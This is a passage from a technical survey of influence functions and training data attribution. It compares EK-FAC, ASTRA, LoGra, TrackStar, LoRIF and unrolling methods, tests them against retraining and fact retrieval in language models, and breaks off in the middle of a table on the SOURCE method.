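Retraining such models without single passages was infeasible. They compared EK-FAC's estimates with the solution of a nearby optimisation problem, which the damped formula is meant to approximate, on small regression networks, image classifiers and the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC agreed with that solution about as well as LiSSA did, and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both agreed with it better than a plain dot product of gradients did. This shows that the approximate inverse was good enough for estimating that solution, but not that it predicts the results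 of retraining.

Once the solve was fast, the training gradients became the bottleneck. Computing them for the whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried selecting 10,000 passages per query by their overlap in words, which is fast but cannot find passages related to the query only in meaning. They also tried computing each training gradient once and comparing it with many queries together. To fit hundreds of query vectors in memory, they compressed each layer's table to rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 products of a column and a row, with negligible error. They scanned at least 10 million passages with this second method, still only a fraction of the corpus.

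Others have since used the method on open models. *Usable XAI* (2024) reimplemented it for four, the largest of which was LLaMA2-13B. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ruis and colleagues with models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Leaving out the attention parameters may reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a test on a tiny language model in which the accuracy score was 0.612 with them and 0.523 without them. Leaving them out cut scoring time by about a quarter but hardly changed the fitting time of 1.2 hours.

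### Correcting the EK-FAC solution

EK-FAC is fast but has a fixed error, while the series behind LiSSA is slow but keeps improving. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method they call ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC solution and repeats

s ← s + α(P + λI)⁻¹[∇q − (G + λI)s],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix. The square brackets hold the amount by which s fails to solve the true damped equation, with G estimated from a random batch. EK-FAC converts this shortfall into a correction.

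Suppose the true damped curvature along some direction is 2, EK-FAC estimates it as 2.5, and the query gradient is 1. EK-FAC's solution is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The shortfall is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a correction of 0.08. With α = 1, the solution becomes 0.48, then 0.496, and approaches the correct value of 0.5. The error would shrink just as quickly if the curvature were a thousand times smaller and EK-FAC's estimate were off by the same proportion. The plain series lacks this property, so it converges slowly in flat directions.

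Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at equal damping, on 100 queries for each of several tasks. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained repeatedly on each half, which for GPT-2 meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. It reached about 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores from several trained networks.

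The largest gain was on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. EK-FAC needs further assumptions for convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, so it had more room for improvement there. The only language model in the comparison was GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so the evidence that a better inverse helps is broader for small classifiers and regression networks than for language models.

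ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 repetitions on the tasks where its progress was plotted, and a step size of 0.01 worked for all of them. The best step size for the plain series varied from 0.01 to 1. The extra repetitions add little to the computation for a query, which already requires a pass over the training set.

### Compressing the training gradients

The remaining methods try to reduce the computation in that pass by simplifying the curvature, the gradients, or both. The simplest, gradient similarity, ignores curvature by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. It scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. The damped formula approaches this dot product, up to a constant factor, when λ is far larger than every eigenvalue. Some versions of gradient similarity also divide by the lengths of both gradients.

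TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up such dot products over checkpoints saved during training:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇q(θₜ)·∇ℓ(z, θₜ),

where ηₜ is the step size at checkpoint t. One training step on z moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ, so each term estimates how much a step on z lowered the query's loss at the time. No Hessian appears, and the sum ignores what later steps do to the change. Suppose training on z moves a single parameter by 0.4, and each later step on another example halves the displacement. After three such steps only 0.05 is left, but TracIn has counted the full 0.4. (Unrolling methods follow the change through the later steps.)

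Random projection keeps some curvature while storing much less. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces its p entries to a much smaller number k and roughly preserves dot products between gradients. The influence formula then needs only the inverse of a k by k matrix. TRAK projects the gradient of the whole network at once, so its k by k matrix can include links between layers, and it averages over several trained models. However, reducing the gradient of even one 1,000 by 1,000 layer to 4,096 numbers would take a random matrix with about 4 billion entries.

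LoGra projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it reduces the inputs to 64 numbers and the output gradients to another 64. It then multiplies each number in the first set by each number in the second, which gives a 64 by 64 table of 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices have only 128,000 entries in total. LoGra keeps the curvature among the projected numbers within each layer but ignores curvature between layers.

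TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection and a separate curvature matrix for each layer. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this matrix as the autocorrelation of the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library that implements many of these methods, identifies it as the empirical Fisher, so the factor-of-nine problem above can apply. TrackStar also scales the vectors to unit length. This stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every list, but the scores no longer measure the size of an effect.

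Projection loses information about curvature even when it preserves dot products well. For example, if it combines two directions with eigenvalues 10 and 0.001 equally into one stored number, the curvature for that number is about 5, and the flat direction can no longer be detected.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on GPT-2 small, trained on Wikipedia articles. With 575 gigabytes of projected gradients, the plain dot product had an LDS of 0.058, TrackStar 0.262 and LoGra 0.312. The much higher scores of TrackStar and LoGra suggest that even a crude approximation of curvature helps. EK-FAC, using uncompressed gradients, reached 0.394 and stored only 2.1 gigabytes, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries because it recomputed every training gradient. LoGra took three and a half minutes. When Li and colleagues cut LoGra's storage to 36 gigabytes, its LDS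 fell to 0.137.

LoGra spent 96% of its query time reading gradients from disk. Li and colleagues' own method, LoRIF, reduces this time by storing the gradients in a smaller form. Its most compact version stores each projected table as one column times one row, which takes 128 numbers for a 64 by 64 table instead of 4,096. LoRIF also keeps only the directions of largest curvature in the projected space and gives all the others a curvature of λ. In the middle of the range, it nearly matched LoGra's LDS (0.207 against 0.214) with 17 gigabytes instead of 144. With 511 gigabytes it reached 0.343, which was below EK-FAC's score.

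They also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, processing 1,000 queries in under four minutes. Retraining was impossible at that size, so they took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the query's text became. LoRIF beat LoGra on this test, which is a much weaker check than the LDS. A separate experiment on GPT-2 small addressed the original question more directly. They removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024, repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds, and found a rank correlation of 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

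These query times leave out the pass over the data that builds the store. According to *Traceprop* (2026), one or two such passes often take more computation than the fine-tuning run. Its method instead records compressed gradients and their covariance during training, which computes gradients anyway. However, a gradient recorded halfway through training reflects parameters that have since changed. *Bergson* can also stream through the training data once for a fixed set of queries, with no compression and almost no storage, but a new query then requires another pass.

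A finer approximation of the curvature isn't always worth the extra computation. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with compressed gradients of GPT-2-type models and checked whether the top-ranked examples had a known property, such as a particular grammatical construction. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues took another pass over the data and brought no clear improvement, so they used plain K-FAC. The correction may still matter for full gradients or when influence estimates are evaluated with the LDS.

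In the table, p is the number of parameters and k is the number of values stored per example. The computation listed for the first five methods covers only the solve. These methods also need the training gradients, which a batch of queries can share.

| Method | Curvature used | Memory | Cost per query | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Full damped Gauss-Newton | A few vectors of length p | One product over the full data per step | Stopping early; fails with noisy batches |
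| LiSSA | Full damped Gauss-Newton | A few vectors of length p | Often thousands of batch products | Stopping early, which suppresses flat directions; batch noise |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | About 2p for square layers | A few matrix multiplications per layer | Treating inputs and output gradients as independent; no links between layers |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC directions with measured eigenvalues | About 3p for square layers | A few matrix multiplications per layer | Wrong directions; no links between layers |
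| ASTRA | Full damped Gauss-Newton, with EK-FAC as a guide | As EK-FAC, plus a few vectors | A few hundred batch products | Batch noise; stopping early |
| Gradient similarity | None | None, or k per example if compressed | One dot product per example | Missing curvature |
| TracIn | None | Saved checkpoints | One dot product per example and checkpoint | Ignoring what later training does to a change |
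| TRAK | One k by k matrix for the whole network | k per example, for each model | Reading the store, then dot products | Directions lost in projection |
| LoGra | One projected matrix per layer | k per example | Reading the store, then dot products | Directions lost in projection; no links between layers |
| TrackStar | One projected matrix per layer, from training examples and queries | k per example | Reading the store, then dot products | As LoGra; scaling removes the size of effects |
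| LoRIF | Largest projected directions per layer | Often far below k per example | Reading a smaller store, then dot products | Projection and low-rank compression |

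## What a high influence score says about a network

Better solvers and curvature estimates help only if the influence formula estimates something worth knowing. For linear models it usually does, because its estimates track leave-one-out retraining. For neural networks, the estimates often disagree with retraining, and researchers dispute both why this happens and whether retraining is the right comparison.

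### Influence estimates and retrained networks

Koh and Liang found good agreement on a convolutional network, but it had only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the agreement holds for other networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because their Iris networks were small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian, which ruled out a poor solve as the cause of any errors. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training example, and trained for another 7,500 steps from the same parameters (a warm start). They did this for about a sixth of the training examples and compared the influence estimates with the actual changes in loss on the test flower with the highest loss.

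Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay the correlation was 0.508, and they had to add damping of 0.001 because the Hessian was singular. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 50, and it also fell considerably when they increased the depth to eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and they suggested that strong curvature makes the linear approximation inaccurate. In their largest experiment, which used a ResNet-50 on the large photograph dataset ImageNet, even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results. They concluded that influence estimates for deep networks are often wrong and that their accuracy varies a lot between test examples.

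Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network. Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation for any kind of network they tried, including a Bayesian one. Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests, so the trends they found may have been partly due to chance. But the rerun was an easy test of depth, because it retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem, much like logistic regression, however deep the network is.

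On larger problems the two groups agree. When Epifano and colleagues moved to MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They attributed this partly to the retraining, during which the test loss on MNIST jumped sharply. The jump suggests that the network had left the minimum where they had computed the influence. They also questioned rank correlation as a measure, because it was 0.85 both for an Iris network whose estimates matched the true changes and for an MNIST network whose estimates were far off.

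### From retraining to the influence estimate in five steps

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured where the disagreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining comes from. They turned leave-one-out retraining into the influence estimate one step at a time and recorded how much the network's outputs changed at each step.

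The three-number model from the start illustrates the steps. Its training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and its total loss is lowest at θ = 3. Suppose training stopped early, at θ = 1, and we want to know the effect of removing the 6, using damping of 1.

| Step | What changes | Resulting θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Minimise the loss on 1 and 2 from random parameters | 1.5 | |
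| Warm start | Start from θ = 1 instead | 1.5 | Warm-start gap: 0 |
| Damping | Add ½(θ − 1)² to the loss | 1.333 | Proximity gap: 0.167 |
| Fixed predictions | Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing predictions | −0.667 | Non-convergence gap: 2 |
| Linear approximation | Use the damped influence formula | −0.25 | Linearisation error: 0.417 |
| Approximate solve | Use LiSSA, run to convergence | −0.25 | Solver error: 0 |

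Retraining raises θ by 0.5, while the influence formula predicts a fall of 1.25. They don't even have the same sign.

The warm-start gap is zero here because the model is convex. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the starting point usually matters. Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, with losses ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² and ½(θ₁ − 3)². Training reaches (3, 1), which fits both examples exactly. Without the second example, every pair that adds up to 4 fits the data, so a warm start stays at (3, 1). A cold start from (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), because gradient descent moves both parameters by the same amount. The influence formula also predicts no change, because the second example has a gradient of zero at (3, 1).

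The proximity gap comes from damping, which Bae and colleagues compare to retraining from a warm start for only a limited number of steps.

In the three-number model, most of the disagreement is the non-convergence gap. The 6 was raising θ, so removing it should lower θ. Retraining without it raises θ from 1 to 1.5 only because training continues, and more training on all three numbers would have raised θ to 3. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the change as a nuisance because it is unrelated to the removed example. To eliminate it, they needed a training objective for which the unfinished network is already optimal.

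### The proximal Bregman response function

Let yˢ be the network's current output on a training example and ℓ(y) the loss at some other output y. The Bregman divergence is

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ℓ′(yˢ)(y − yˢ).

D is the height of the loss at y above the tangent to the loss curve at yˢ. If the loss is convex in the output, D is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays at yˢ. For the loss ½(y − t)², where t is the label, D equals ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on t. For the usual classification loss, minimising D amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class for a handwritten 7, D is lowest when that probability stays at 0.9, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

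To remove an example z from a network with parameters θˢ, Bae and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θˢ)) − ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where fᵢ(θ) is the output on training example i, the sum includes z itself, and λ is the damping. (They average the sum instead, and divide the loss on z by n to match.) If z has an adjustable weight in front of its loss, the minimising θ becomes a function of that weight. They call this function the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. "Proximal" refers to the last term, which keeps the parameters close to θˢ.

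The first term keeps the network's predictions on all the training data close to their current values, whether or not they are correct. Only the middle term favors changing the network, by rewarding a higher loss on z. The PBRF therefore describes how the current network would change if its loss on z increased while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible.

For the three-number model, the objective is 3 × ½(θ − 1)² − ½(θ − 6)² + ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = −0.667. The parameter therefore falls by 1.667, close to its fall of 1.5 in the fully trained model.

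The influence formula with Gauss-Newton curvature and damping exactly solves a linearised version of this problem. That version treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, the divergences as quadratic, and the loss on z as linear. Only the last approximation makes a difference in the three-number model. The difference is large because the 6 supplies a third of the curvature of the training loss, far more than one example usually does in a large dataset. This PBRF problem is also the nearby optimisation problem that Grosse and colleagues solved to check EK-FAC.

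### How large the differences are

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time. The steps that start from the trained parameters ran for half as many epochs (passes over the data) as the original training. To reduce randomness, the cold start reused the original initial parameters and, for the original number of epochs, the same batch order. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data before and after each step.

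| Network and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
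| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks differ in the number and scale of their outputs. They don't have to add up to the total disagreement, since changes from different steps can partly cancel.

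For the image and regression networks, the influence estimate is very close to the PBRF, and almost all of the disagreement with retraining comes from the steps between retraining and the PBRF. The transformer has by far the largest linearisation and solver errors, but they are small compared with its other differences. It was the only language model, and it trained for ten epochs because it soon began to overfit.

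Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on MNIST test images. For ResNet-20, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the PBRF, 0.09 with warm-start retraining and −0.06 with cold-start retraining. For a perceptron, the figures were 0.99, 0.35 and 0.01. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. With 20 removed examples, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.23, so most of the correlations with retraining could be due to chance.

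Next they varied the settings of a perceptron on MNIST. Weight decay reduced all five differences, which is consistent with the high correlation that Basu and colleagues found on Iris when they used weight decay. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping brought the estimate closer to the PBRF by reducing the linearisation and solver errors, but it also moved the PBRF further from the retrained network by widening the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no strong effect on any of the differences.

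This doesn't quite contradict the idea that influence estimates fail because the linear approximation fails. The penalties in the PBRF keep its solution close to the current network, where a linear approximation works best. The approximation may still be bad over the longer distances that retraining covers.

### Whether agreement with the PBRF is enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates for networks aren't inherently fragile, and that the PBRF could replace leave-one-out retraining as the standard for judging them. Using the PBRF makes sense for comparing solvers, which requires a fixed target that doesn't depend on how long one retrains. Their argument is weaker as a defence of influence functions, because they designed the PBRF so that its linear approximation is the influence formula. Close agreement therefore shows that the approximation works, but the usefulness of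 the scores needs separate evidence.

In an experiment reported in an appendix, the trained network was trained further twice, once on all the data and once without the example. Taking the difference between the two results removes the effect of longer training without using Bregman divergences. In the three-number model, this difference is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, the influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference. The correlations were −0.14 to 0.57 with ordinary warm-start retraining and 0.71 to 0.88 with the PBRF. So influence scores do carry information about how leaving out the example would change the result of further training.

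The scores also help find mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked each image by its estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did about as well. The only baseline was random inspection, so the test doesn't show whether a simpler ranking, such as by loss, would have worked as well.

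Neither test involves a network trained from scratch without the example. In the model with two parameters, the second example has an influence of zero because the model fits it perfectly, which makes its gradient zero. Yet training without it gives θ₁ = 2 instead of 3, because the example determined which of many equally good solutions training reached. Someone who wants to find and fix errors in an existing network can ignore this difference, but the PBRF is the wrong measure for someone asking whether a model would have produced a passage if a certain author's books had been left out of its training data.

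### Testing whether top-ranked examples are relevant

People often read the top-ranked examples hoping to learn where a network's ability came from. Even a perfect estimate of the PBRF might not show this, because a text can score highly for a feature that only tends to accompany the relevant one.

Sindlinger and colleagues built language-model training sets for which the source of an ability is at least partly known. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, used a parser to find the sentences that contain it, and trained two GPT-2-type models, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without those sentences. They then tested both models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If the full model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model doesn't, the full model's success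 depends on the removed sentences. They used only pairs that met this condition as queries.

For each query they ranked five million training sentences (slightly more for facts) by influence contrast, which is the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. Precision at ten is the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The table shows results for the largest set. The accuracy columns give the percentage of all test pairs that each model got right.

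| Construction | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items ("not … anymore") | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
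| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC is best on all four constructions, but its precision ranges from 30% to 86%. TrackStar does much worse on wh-islands than gradient similarity, which uses no curvature. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the sentence probabilities for length, the order of the three methods stayed the same but some of the figures changed. Only 8 queries on negative polarity items remained, and K-FAC's precision on them dropped to 27.5%, while its precision on reflexives rose to 46.2%.

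They also compared these methods with BM25, a search-engine formula that doesn't use the network. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexives, was about as good as the best influence method on wh-islands, and did worse on the other two constructions. The two sentences in a reflexive query differ in a single word, so the contrast in BM25 scores depends on that word alone, and any sentence containing "himself" will rank highly. Matching words is enough to find such sentences, but it doesn't show which of them affected the model.

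The contrast requires a matching incorrect sentence, which someone investigating an ordinary model output seldom has. Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone gave similar results for wh-islands and quantifiers after "there", but not for reflexives and negative polarity items.

According to Sindlinger and colleagues, most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the property were still linguistically relevant, so they are not necessarily mistakes. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model link the pronoun to the subject. Precision on reflexives was higher for models trained on less text, and the larger models' top ten contained more of these related constructions. Precision may therefore fall because larger models learn from a wider range of sentences, not because the scores get worse.

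Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much models can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set and found that models still learned the construction, apparently from related phrases. They also cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence.

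The filtering experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but it doesn't show whether high-ranking sentences without the property also mattered. Testing that would require removing those sentences and training again. Some indirect evidence does suggest that the rankings reflect learning. Precision was almost always higher for queries that the model had learned from the filtered sentences than for queries that it had not, even under stricter definitions of learning, although the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands. All of these results come from one random seed per model.

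### Finding the documents that state a fact

Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer for three different wordings. They kept the facts whose two names appear together at least ten times in the training data. To filter the data, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both names. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that mention it without the other.

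The filtering had surprisingly little effect. On the 601 facts that Common Corpus supports well enough, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. For a second model, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, it fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts. The first full model had learned about 113 of the facts and the second about 660. Only 52 and 261 of these were lost, so more than half remained after filtering. The filter may have missed some sentences that stated the facts under other names, and some correct answers may have been good guesses.

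For the facts that depended on the removed sentences, precision at ten was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. This is far above chance, since only a tiny fraction of the five million candidate sentences mention both names. But most of the top-ranked sentences didn't state the fact. TrackStar did best here, closely followed by K-FAC.

Earlier work found the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced TrackStar and found it worse than BM25 at retrieving training examples that state or imply a fact, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. When Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models far larger than GPT-2, the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In a cleaner experiment, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts that were new to it, so they knew which sentences had taught it each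 fact. BM25 was still better than TracIn at finding those sentences.

A sentence can make a correct answer more likely without stating the fact, so a high score for such a sentence doesn't show that influence scores fail for facts. As an invented example, suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" by adding three numbers for each candidate word: how common the word is, how well it fits after "The capital of … is", and how strongly the model links it to Poland. The model then exponentiates the totals and rescales them into probabilities.

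| Candidate | Commonness | Fit with the phrase | Link to Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Prague | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| the | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

"Warsaw" has a probability of 0.45. If we remove the texts that link it to Poland, its total falls to 3 and its probability to 0.23. Removing the texts that only mention Warsaw, which lowers its commonness from 1 to 0, has the same effect. If we instead remove the sentences about other countries' capitals, from which the model learned that a city's name belongs after the phrase, both cities lose 2 points and the probability of "Warsaw" falls to 0.16. In this model, sentences like "The capital of Germany is Berlin" as a group affect the answer about Poland more than the sentences that state that answer.

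An influence contrast between "Warsaw" and "Prague" cancels the fit with the phrase, which is the same for both, but not the effect of how common each name is, so sentences that merely mention Warsaw can still rank highly. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, where about 66% of the sentences contained only one of the two names in the fact and 19% contained both. Some used the phrasing of the relation with a different answer, or with neither name.

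About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text far more weight than the same name in a long paragraph. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranks to this scaling, so the ranks probably reflect the method more than the model.

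Texts about one fact can also interfere with a model's answers about another. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out sentences about Warsaw, the model began to correctly answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic, presumably because "Warsaw", the capital of Poland, no longer competed as an answer.

Conversely, a document can state a fact and have almost no influence on whether the model can reproduce it. If thousands of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes very little, just as removing one of two identical points barely moved the regression line. BM25 still ranks such a page highly because its score depends mainly on the words the page shares with the query.

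## Training randomness and influence on a distribution of models

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of their models once, with one random seed. Another seed would have changed the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, and either change alone can produce a different network.

We can train the three-number model, with examples 1, 2 and 6, for three steps from θ = 0, moving θ halfway towards one example at each step. Training ends at θ = 3.625 if the order is 1, 2, 6 and at 1.75 if it is 6, 2, 1. Longer training with shrinking steps would bring both runs to 3, because this model has only one minimum. A network usually has many, so the starting point can matter however long training lasts.

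In the earlier model with losses ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² and ½(θ₁ − 3)², training on both examples always ends at (3, 1), but without the second example the result depends on the starting point. If we draw each starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, removing the second example lowers θ₁ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The average change is 1.4 times the standard deviation, so about one retraining in thirteen would raise θ₁ instead of lowering it.

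For a single example in a network, the ratio is usually much worse. Suppose removing an example raises a query's loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.071, so a single comparison gets the sign wrong 44% of the time.

### How often one example has a detectable effect

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, 2023) measured how often the effect of one example can be distinguished from training noise. They treated the trained network as a random variable and drew 50 samples by training ten times and saving the network after each of the last five epochs. The ten runs differed either in their starting parameters or only in their batch order. They repeated this with each training example removed in turn, and used a t-test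 to check whether the average change in a test image's loss differed from zero.

To cover every pair of a training image and a test image, Nguyen and colleagues used tiny datasets. The 150 training images of three MNIST digits gave 135,000 pairs, and the 500 training images from CIFAR-10 gave 250,000. The test gives each pair a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training example had no effect. They plotted the p-values and reported their averages. Each average limits the share of pairs that can have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the last column of the table gives this limit.

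| Network and data | What differed between runs | Average p-value | Share of pairs below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, three digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 | At most 70% |
| Same | Batch order | 0.025 | At least 50% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Starting parameters | 0.692 | At most 32% |
| Same | Batch order | 0.487 or 0.623 | At most 54% or 40% |
| Vision transformer, three digits | Batch order | 0.786 | At most 23% |

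The paper gives both figures for batch order on CIFAR-10. With fixed starting parameters, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on every test digit. Elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues describe pairs with a reliable effect as rare, and as practically non-existent for the vision transformer. They also trained the small network on all 60,000 MNIST images and tested 1,000 pairs, whose p-values averaged 0.761.

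These averages probably make single examples look less important than they are. If no example had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, and real effects would lower the average. Averages of 0.7 or 0.8 therefore suggest that the test is too strict. A likely reason is that the networks trained with and without an example began from the same parameters. Much of the noise then cancels when one subtracts their losses, but the test counts all of it. (The test also treats the 2,500 possible pairings of 50 networks with 50 others as separate observations, which is an error in the opposite direction.)

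In these experiments, the average influence scores correlated with the effect of one extra training step on the example, but not with the average effects of retraining. This fits the earlier finding that influence estimates match the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small change to the existing network.

### Differentiating through the steps of training

The influence formula ignores how training reached its final parameters. Unrolled differentiation takes this into account by differentiating the training procedure itself. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to the weight of example z. It starts at zero, and with one example per batch, a training step of size η updates it to

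r ← (I − ηH)r − η∇ℓ(z, θ),

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only if that batch is z. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which fades fastest in steep directions. The last term adds the new push from z. At the end of training, multiplying r by the query's gradient gives the influence on the query.

In the three-step runs above, η is 0.5 and the curvature is 1. If the 6 comes first, its gradient is −6, so r becomes 3. The next two steps halve it to 1.5 and then 0.75. If the 6 comes last, θ is 1.25 when it arrives, its gradient is −4.75, and r ends at 2.375. In both orders, skipping the 6 lowers the final θ by exactly the final r. The influence formula gives 1 for both orders, because it uses only the minimum at θ = 3.

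Unrolling therefore doesn't require a converged network or a single minimum, but it takes a lot of computation. The update above needs little memory but must be repeated throughout training for each training example. Working backwards from the query gives the influence of all training examples at once, though a simple implementation has to store the parameters at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network to which anyone had then applied exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters.

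### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The sum over the steps in a segment then has a simple form. Let σ be the curvature of the average training loss along some direction. A segment of K steps of size η multiplies the example's gradient along that direction by

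(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ,

whereas the influence formula multiplies it by 1/σ. Every later segment then shrinks the effect by a factor of e^(−ηKσ), using that segment's own values.

For 100 steps of size 0.1, the factors are:

| Curvature σ | Influence formula, 1/σ | SOURCE, one segment | Influence formula with damping of 0.1 | Fraction left after another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.00 |
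| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 0.99 |

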